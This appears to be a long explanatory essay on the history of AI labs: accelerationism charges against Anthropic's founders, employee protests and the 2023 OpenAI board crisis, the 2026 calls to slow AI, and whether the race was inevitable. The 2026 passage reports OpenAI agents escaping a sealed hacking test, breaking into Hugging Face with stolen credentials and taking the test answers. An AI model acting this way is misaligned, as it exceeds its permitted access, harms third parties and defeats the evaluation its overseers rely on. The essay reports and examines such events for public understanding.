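### The case that they were accelerationists

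Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, argued in 2025 that the founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. He thinks scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 and then founding a competitor sped the field up so much that no later good work could compensate. He also criticises Anthropic for asking California to weaken a 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, especially the parts that let the state act before any harm had occurred, and for campaigning about risks that were easy for it to address.

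People at OpenAI justified scaling partly by claiming that somebody else would have done it and that a lead would give them more time for safety. He replies to the first claim that Google's leaders would not pay for giant models until ChatGPT forced them to, and he guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by at least a few years. He replies to the second that OpenAI published and sold its results.

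The third justification is avoiding a "hardware overhang". If researchers hold back while chips improve, somebody may later scale up suddenly, which could be more dangerous than steady progress. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on human feedback, thinks this effect was real and may have outweighed the benefit of the extra safety research that slower progress would have allowed. Ellen replies that buying chips leads manufacturers to produce more, so scaling early creates some of the hardware it is supposed to use up.

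Ellen says his account is not balanced, and parts of it go too far. Microsoft had trained a model with 17 billion parameters by February 2020, so OpenAI was not the only company scaling up its models. Anthropic eventually told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he vetoed it. But Ellen's main point about OpenAI is hard to refute. Anthropic's founders wrote the scaling laws, pushed for the largest jump in model size, and did not control who would benefit.

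A much broader group attacked Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first". It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff, weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. The centre's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the signers as a "rare coalition". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the centre also accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improvement in public while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.

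Nearly 90 people signed at first. Some, like Tegmark, want to stop superintelligence from being built, while others, like Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up, want nearly the opposite. Their shared complaint is hypocrisy. A few signers also had interests or histories of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, which scored far below Anthropic on safety, and Geoffrey Irving urged DeepMind to scale up language models after he arrived there from OpenAI. The charge about the pledges is accurate whoever makes it, but the judgement "not a safe AI company" would apply to every developer of frontier models, and to most of them more strongly than to Anthropic.

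### Amodei's answer

Amodei had answered most of these charges two months earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that Anthropic had always spent a substantial part of its effort on studying and reducing risks, and had supported regulation even when critics called this hype or an attempt to shut out competitors. He also conceded that this was no longer enough. He argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the industry had to improve its models more slowly.

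This was a large change from January 2026, when he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that a pause would have been useless in 2023 because models were too weak to reveal much about deception or loss of control, and he compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now, he argues, an extra year or two would be valuable because the models are informative and dangerous enough to learn from.

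If he is right, the founders' early acceleration did less harm than Ellen thinks, because the years it used up were worth little to safety research. But slow-moving governments could also have used a few more years before the dangerous models arrived, even if no one could learn much from the models of 2023. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared political institutions to a tree creature from *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello.

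Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators lasting access, like that of employees. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, which may require exemptions from competition law. Governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that Anthropic had committed to giving evaluators this access, including desks, badges and laptops, and that Altman quickly promised the same.

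Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei about the pace, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, a New York Times story (Isaac, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already said that he hoped for voluntary slowdowns, in a comment quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). Amodei's essay may have made it easier for the three leaders to say so, which would be the race to the top working as he describes, although a slowdown that starts when everyone else agrees is also easy to support.

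Anthropic committed on its own to only one of the three steps, embedded evaluators, which does not slow it down. The evaluators could tell the public whether the company was keeping to a limit on building. But the policy Anthropic adopted in February requires it to delay a model only when it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, and it makes both judgements itself.

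## What happened when believing staff disagreed with their company?

Anthropic decides for itself when its policy requires it to delay a model, and no other developer has given that decision to outsiders. The firms' own researchers are best placed to dispute such decisions, because they know what the models can do and would be hard to replace. Since 2018 staff have petitioned managers, refused work and resigned in protest. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman.

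### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways that members respond when their organisation is going wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Voice ranges from a private word with a manager to a public letter. Someone who refuses a particular task is doing a little of both, because they keep the job but don't do that work.

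Hirschman cared most about how exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) interact. Managers pay more attention to a complaint from somebody who could leave. But where leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality leave first, and the complaints stop. Hirschman thought Nigeria's state railway stayed bad partly because its most demanding customers had switched to lorries.

Hirschman also saw that people cannot fully leave some organisations. A parent can take a child out of a bad state school but still lives in a society that the school helps to educate, so the parent may have good reason to stay and argue for much longer than a dissatisfied shopper would. A researcher who thinks AI may kill everyone is in the same position, because resigning offers no protection from it. But Hirschman also described officials who opposed the Vietnam War and stayed in the Johnson administration,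 where colleagues treated them as the resident dissenters. This eased the officials' consciences and made their objections easy to predict and discount.

So few people can train a frontier AI model that even a small group's threat to leave is serious. Rivals will often hire a researcher who quits within weeks of their departure, which makes quitting easy but means that the protest strengthens a competitor. Laboratories also pay their staff largely in shares, so an employee who asks the company to slow down is asking it to risk their own savings, and one who leaves too early may get no shares at all.

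### Google staff and military work

The first big dispute was over military work and had little to do with AGI. In March 2018 Gizmodo revealed that Google was supplying software to Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers had already refused to build an "air gap", the physical separation from other networks that classified work requires, and that managers postponed the feature.

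On 1 June the head of Google's cloud division told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract when it ended in March 2019. Within a week, Google published its AI principles, which included a ban on weapons. Google had told staff Maven was worth $9 million, but emails that The Intercept obtained showed that executives expected it to grow to $250 million a year. Google therefore gave up a useful way into military work, but little money for a company that had taken in about $110 billion the year before.

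The signers wrote about killing, users' trust and Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". People could agree with them without believing in transformative AI. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, so the protest changed Google's conduct but not the programme. Google's restraint gradually weakened. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, and in February 2025 it removed the ban. The ban lasted six years and eight months, longer than any other concession staff protests have won at the large AI firms.

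By 2024 protest had become riskier. That April Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its contract with Israel. In August TIME's *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* revealed that nearly 200 people at DeepMind had signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. The letter was dated 16 May and the signers were about 5 percent of DeepMind's staff, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*.

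The signers feared that Google was breaking its own AI principles. They wanted it to cut off military users and set up new oversight, according to The Decoder's *Dispute over AI ethics*. Google replied that Nimbus was not meant for military use, but the signers found this answer too vague. At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told employees that DeepMind would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance. She also said she had joined and stayed because of Google's record on responsible AI, according to notes seen by TIME's Perrigo.

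The DeepMind letter had no effect that outsiders can detect, and nine months later Google dropped the ban that the signers had accused it of breaking. The size of the protest does not explain why it failed when the 2018 Maven protest succeeded, because the 4,000 Maven signers were also about 5 percent of the staff of Google's parent company at the time. The DeepMind signers' demand was more expensive, because they wanted Google to refuse a whole class of customer, while the Maven signers objected to one small contract that Google could abandon cheaply. The threat to quit was also weaker after Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and Google was afraid of falling behind OpenAI.

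The motives behind the DeepMind letter are harder to classify. Its signers were arguing about war, not superintelligence. But DeepMind's founders had asked for a military ban in 2014 as part of their plan for AGI, so staff who joined because of that plan were partly defending a condition that came from the founders' belief in AGI.

In February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on Claude, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided". According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they wanted both companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. They accused the government of playing on each company's fear that its rival would give in first. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google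 and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they argued that this tactic would fail once people at each company knew the others' positions.

The reasoning was sound, but the staff who now knew where the others stood did not sign their companies' contracts. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, and by April Google was close to doing so. More than 20 directors, vice-presidents and senior researchers from DeepMind joined the letter asking Pichai to refuse, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. The signatories argued that harmful uses could happen on an air-gapped network without Google's staff knowing. In 2018 nine engineers had delayed the air gap by refusing to build it, but eight years later Google had the technology and staff could only object to its use.

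After Google signed, Turner and others resigned, while some colleagues chose to organise. Fortune (2026) reported in May that DeepMind employees had turned to the Communication Workers Union to try to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using Google's AI. A union can make employees' influence depend less on a few people whom the company needs to keep.

### Five days in November 2023

Dissenters at OpenAI had the legal power to remove the chief executive, which Google's never had. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was the only employee among the four. In a later deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he said he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati,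 the chief technology officer.

The directors gave the public no examples. Helen Toner, one of the four, later said that Altman had misinformed them about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told them that he owned its start-up fund. She also had her own quarrel with him, because he had tried to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared the launch of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. So the dispute was more about honesty than about any particular model. Honesty was especially important to the directors because they were supposed to control AGI and depended on Altman to tell them about it.

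By Monday Satya Nadella had offered Altman and Greg Brockman a new laboratory at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter saying they might follow the two men unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there would be jobs for everybody. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

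The threat was very credible because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's models and owned the computers that ran them, so the staff could have resumed work fairly quickly. If the directors had held out, they would have kept a nearly empty nonprofit while the people and much of the technology passed to a commercial company with no duty to humanity. The founders had written the directors' power into the company's structure, but it was worthless once the staff could move the laboratory's work elsewhere.

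The signers' reasons are hard to separate. Many were angry that the directors would not explain themselves. Staff also stood to lose a lot of money, because they expected to sell shares within weeks at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company collapsed. Some employees have described social pressure to sign. Belief in AGI was another reason, because people who thought OpenAI's work would decide the future did not want the company to fall apart.

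The letter records one disagreement about principle. Its signers complained that the directors had told OpenAI's managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true under the Charter, which puts humanity's interests first. But very few employees of any company would accept it, so a safety rule that depends on their acceptance offers little protection.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new board with the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, the only director kept from the old board. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up the following July. In March 2024 a law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that the old directors had acted within their powers, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that they had removed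 him because trust had broken down, not because of concern about safety or the pace of development. Altman rejoined the board that month.

The crisis permanently changed OpenAI's conduct, but in the opposite direction from what Sutskever had wanted, and Altman became much harder to remove. The episode also makes it hard to assume that employees will use their power to promote caution, because the largest and most effective staff revolt at any AI company defeated the people trying to restrain its leader.

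### A fifth of the computers

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike. It called the work "superalignment". OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fails once a model does things that people cannot judge, such as writing a million lines of unfamiliar code. To solve this, the team planned to build an AI about as good as a human researcher, check it carefully and use it to do much of the remaining safety research.

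In December 2023 the team published an experiment that used a weak model to train a strong one, as a small-scale version of humans supervising a superintelligence. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2, many of them wrong. On language tasks GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor but clearly worse than if it had learned from correct answers. This gave some hope that a strong model would not simply copy its supervisor's mistakes, but it also showed that weak supervision loses part of what the strong model can do. GPT-4 also had no reason to deceive its supervisor, so the experiment did not test that risk.

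Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people, that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20 percent of computing power it was promised. Managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips even though it was using far less than that. The promise did not say whether the team would get 20 percent every year or have that amount spread over four years, and it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. OpenAI was buying chips so quickly that even the full amount would soon have been a small share of its total.

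Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other in the middle of May. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been struggling to get computing power. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members into other groups, under John Schulman, another co-founder. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. By then, according to the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, about half of the company's roughly 30 people working on the safety of AGI had gone.

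The dissenters' motive is clear here because the whole dispute was about superintelligence. OpenAI's commitment to its superalignment team lasted ten months. Leike said he had argued inside the company for some time before he and its leaders reached a breaking point. The dissenters persuaded OpenAI to announce the team, which helped the company recruit, but they could not get the team the chips that other researchers wanted for the next product.

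### The exit agreements

The resignations of 2024 also exposed how OpenAI had tried to keep former staff quiet. Vox reported on 17 May that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it or mention the agreement. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, refused to sign, although he expected to lose about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

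OpenAI made departing employees choose between keeping their money in the company and speaking out. In Hirschman's terms, it charged them for combining exit with voice. Most of them had most of their money in OpenAI, which probably distorts the public record of why people left before 2024.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back shares, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed it. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI released former employees from the agreements and said it had never cancelled anyone's shares. In July, Anthropic admitted that it had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and it dropped them too.

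In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements against criticism, let staff report risks anonymously to directors and regulators, and not punish those who went public when other routes failed. They warned of losing control of AI and of human extinction. California lawmakers took up part of the request in SB 53, which protects employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks.

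This was the quickest and most lasting success of any protest by believers. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by conceding, and the concession changed what people could say about the company but not what it built.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In 2026 the debate turned to the pace of AI development. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's code. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and the model-hosting company Hugging Face.

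The agents were taking a test of hacking ability in a sealed environment. They found an unknown flaw that let them reach the internet, then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face and take the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own test was the source.

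A week later staff at the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatures in an early version and more than 1,300 by September. The signatories warned that automating AI research could push progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

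It was an odd protest, because many of the signers ran the companies. Dario Amodei signed with several of his co-founders. Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, also signed. So did several veterans of the earlier disputes, including Leike as an employee of Anthropic and Schulman as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Sutskever. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

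Support was broad partly because the signers asked little of their employers, none of which had to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to did not want a pause, only the ability to arrange one later. They made their request to the government, arguing that no company could risk slowing down alone.

Axios calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would be better off slowing down. Promises can't solve that problem without enforcement. But the signers may face an easier one. If each laboratory would prefer to slow down whenever the others did, it needs only reliable evidence that they are slowing down. Schulman seems to have had this in mind when he commented on the statement. He valued it for establishing "common knowledge" that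 coordination might be needed, and he wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the US government.

Individual staff protested more sharply in September. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of controlling and monitoring its models well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Two days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He argued that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them and were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to get there first.

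Two colleagues still at the company supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everybody within ten years above 10 percent and admitted that the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes a post in which Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

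Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen it compromise on safety to beat a competitor. He feared that pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which suggests he was sincere, although he still owned shares in OpenAI.

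Nobody reported that Hubinger or Marks was punished, which is to Anthropic's credit. Their position also resembles that of Hirschman's resident dissenters. A company can employ people who say publicly that its product may cause extinction and still keep building it. Employing them may even reassure customers and recruits that someone is worrying about the risk.

### What the companies did next

OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause some training while they investigated what their models had done. Nolan attributes this partly to the July statement, but the break-ins alone would have been reason enough, and Altman said that the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI's pause. That pause was short, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, a few days before it released Astra.

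The government was not eager to pause either. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said OpenAI had been trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits. If he is right, the company was asking Washington for restraint in general while lobbying against a specific form of it.

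Amodei published his three-step plan in September. Later that month, the White House signed an accord with AI companies that recommended steps similar to his first, which was to embed outside evaluators. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by November, Californian officials had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and a revised bill in Congress had added self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks it covered. Neither the Californian proposals nor the bill had become law.

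The first real limit on building came on 30 November. Anthropic had put off the pre-training of its next model, the first and most expensive stage, from November until at least January to allow more time for security work. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build later ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days.

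The 14-day wait is meant to interrupt recursive self-improvement, in which each model helps build the next one faster. If new models arrive every six months, the wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8 percent. If AI shortened the cycle to two weeks, the wait would double it. The rule therefore has little effect now but would have more in the situation the signers fear, provided Anthropic still kept it.

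Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and an international agreement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected that Amodei was calling for a slowdown while running the company that was winning. On this view, a general slowdown would suit Anthropic, whatever Amodei's motives.

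The November measures are hard to credit to staff protest in particular, because the chief executive had signed the staff's statement and written the plan himself. Worried employees may have made it easier for him to justify the delay to investors, but they had not slowed the company before then. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's estimate of the company's speed-up with Amodei's own appeals for a slowdown.

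### Where the leavers took their objections

Most of the believers who left OpenAI in protest went on to start or join other AI developers. One group founded Anthropic, a competitor, in 2021, and Leike joined it within two weeks of resigning in 2024. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo is the main exception. He was free to speak because he had refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, and he has since published forecasts and criticism.

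A departure can restrain the old employer if it frightens managers or tells them what to change. Exit alone is a poor signal, because a company that loses a researcher can blame the pay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls asking people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says that after a few such messages the rivals almost always take more interest in the practice. If so, the messages combine exit with voice, but Amodei is not a neutral witness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

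Amodei also admits that Anthropic is best able to raise its rivals' standards when it leads, and that leading accelerates the field. Each person who moves there contributes to both effects. Schulman brought an interest in safety, but he had also helped create ChatGPT, so Anthropic gained a very able model builder too.

OpenAI may have lost less restraint than the list of departures suggests. Leike's team was not getting the chips it needed, so managers were already overruling his criticism before he left. His research on supervising stronger models could continue at Anthropic with more support, and other laboratories can use whatever Anthropic publishes. The industry as a whole may have gained from his move.

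That calculation assumes that the average level of care across laboratories matters most. If one careless laboratory is enough to cause a catastrophe, careful people are most useful where their colleagues are least careful, and those are the places they are most likely to leave. Even if Anthropic hired the best safety researchers in the world, it would still be at risk from a model that another laboratory trained without them.

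## Would the race have come without them?

The usual defence of believers accused of speeding up AI is that somebody else would soon have done the same work. Altman made this argument in 2015, when he proposed a new laboratory to Musk on the grounds that AI was coming whatever anyone did. Even if a race would have started without the believers, it might have started later. A start in 2030 instead of 2022 would have given governments and safety researchers several more years.

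### Computing power and the money to buy it

The best-documented measure of the race is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, estimates that it has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. The earliest models in that trend came from universities such as Montreal, Bonn and Johns Hopkins. The Johns Hopkins language model of September 2010 took about 5 × 10^16 operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, or roughly ten billion times as many.

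This growth began before OpenAI's founding in 2015. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 took about 2 × 10^21 operations. Compute rose nearly sevenfold a year from the Johns Hopkins model to AlphaGo, and a little under fourfold a year from AlphaGo to Grok 4. This comparison is crude because it uses only three models, and believers built AlphaGo. But Epoch AI fitted trends to many models and found growth of about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2022 and four- to fivefold more recently, which doesn't suggest a sudden jump after 2015 either.

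Early growth was cheap because a university group could multiply its computing power by buying a few graphics cards, but later growth was expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put the factor at 3.5 a year. Chips improved much more slowly, and a dollar has bought about 49 percent more AI computing each year since 2023. At that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would have about seven times as much computing after five years. Compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or more than 3,000 times over five years.

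Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the race. Most of it came from decisions to spend money, and anyone who argues that the race had structural causes has to show that the large firms would have spent that money without believers to persuade or frighten them.

The firms had the money and ordinary uses for neural networks, such as choosing advertisements, ranking posts and recognising speech. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had so many of Nvidia's best chips because in 2022 it ran short of computing for Reels, its short-video service. He ordered twice what Reels needed in case something else came along. Cloud companies had another reason to buy chips because they could rent them to anyone.

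The methods were also public. Google researchers outside DeepMind published the transformer in 2017. That December, two years before OpenAI's scaling laws, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu reported that the errors of neural networks fell predictably as their training data grew, in translation, speech and image recognition as well as language modelling. (Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu in 2014 and 2015, so even this discovery had a future founder of Anthropic close by.)

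China would probably have built large models without encouragement from California. Baidu bid against Google for Hinton in 2012, and in 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. In June 2021 a state-backed institute in Beijing unveiled a language model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. But that model came a year after GPT-3, and Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek with money from a hedge fund, is also a believer and has said that his aim is AGI.

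*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, which found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The survey suggests that other people would have been trying to build AGI even if DeepMind and OpenAI had never existed, though few had budgets near DeepMind's. It doesn't suggest that the race could have happened without any believers in transformative AI.

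### What the believers added

Google is the hardest case for the structural explanation. By 2017 it had the transformer, its own chips, an enormous amount of text and far more money than OpenAI, yet OpenAI trained GPT-3. Remmelt Ellen argues that Google would not pay for giant models until ChatGPT forced it to, which is slightly overstated. In April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, Google announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3. But GPT-3 was almost two years old by then, so PaLM doesn't show that Google would have trained a model that large if OpenAI hadn't done it first.

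Believers also changed what other firms thought was normal. Kevin Scott's 2019 email about Google's lead is an example from Microsoft. They did not always foresee this effect. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board to justify a plan, partly because it would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make new efforts harder to fund. Willison published the passage after it came out in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks later, and investors instead funded new laboratories at valuations of billions of dollars. Google, Meta and Amazon all reorganised their AI teams within a year.

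On 3 February 2023, Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Singularity Institute, had "IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the full post, which the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, he wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel peace prize for this.

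The remark reads partly as a tease, since Yudkowsky had spent two decades warning that powerful AI would probably kill everyone. The part about DeepMind has independent support. Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* also credits him with a role. Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit to meet Thiel, so he might have managed without an introduction. But Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference, and it is hard to name another event in 2010 where a rich man was likely to take a plan to build AGI seriously. Altman is the main witness for the claim about OpenAI. He was in a position to know, but he had a reason to share the credit with a critic.

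The claim that Yudkowsky did "more than anyone else" to bring about the AI race is much too strong. He influenced other people who then did the expensive work, and by 2012 neural networks were winning contests without his help.

### A few days, or a few months?

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from human feedback, has estimated how much he accelerated AI. In a footnote to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 essay defending that work, he guessed "wildly" that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top 10. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These last two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three years is about three days.

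Christiano argues that somebody else would have used human feedback once it became commercially important, and that cruder methods would have worked nearly as well in the meantime. He accepts that doing something sooner matters even if it is inevitable, and says this is the main effect of most science and engineering, but he thinks the effect was small in this case. He also concedes that a better argument against him is that safety-minded people helped train large language models at all, which is closer to the charge against Anthropic's founders.

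Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, thought the estimate was far too low. He said that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He also said that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, which he estimated had brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The only other laboratory to have built a similar training system, he said, was Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff.

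Christiano replied that ChatGPT was a sensation because it was free, easy to use and made for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed when GPT-4 came out, if not earlier. He was willing to accept the $10 billion figure once he learned that Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, which made it only a 2–5 percent increase. He guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought much of the extra money would go directly into building AGI. Habryka worried even more that ChatGPT had brought new and less careful companies into the field.

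Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently released without training on human feedback, is only one case and cannot settle the matter. Habryka took its bad behaviour as evidence that human feedback made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it could not. Another participant blamed poor work by Microsoft, since earlier chatbots trained without the method did not have all of Bing's faults.

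The two also disagreed about how to assign credit for the boom. Christiano complained that if people credit all of it to ChatGPT, and then again to OpenAI's existence, to Google's decisions and to the transformer, the causes add up to far more than the effect. Another commenter pointed out that this can be legitimate, because if a company needed both of its founders, each is responsible for the whole company in the sense that it would not exist without them. The race could also have needed the believers as a group without needing any particular one.

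Epoch's figures for later years suggest a larger effect than either man guessed, at least on computing. The AI computing power that chipmakers sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. At the later rate, the growth of 2023 would have taken almost two years, so if ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused all of the difference, they brought the industry's computing capacity forward by nearly a year. That estimate is generous because Nvidia's much better H100 chip reached customers at about the same time. Having the chips a year earlier also wouldn't necessarily bring AGI a year earlier.

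### A model of the race

The timing of the race matters less if the extra competitors made it safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, worked out when an additional competitor makes a race more dangerous. Their model has six parts:

1. There are *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI.
2. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
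3. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
4. Precautions slow a team down. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.
5. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
6. A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With *e* at 0, teams do not care who wins, and with *e* at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

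A large µ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners, and a small µ means the reverse.

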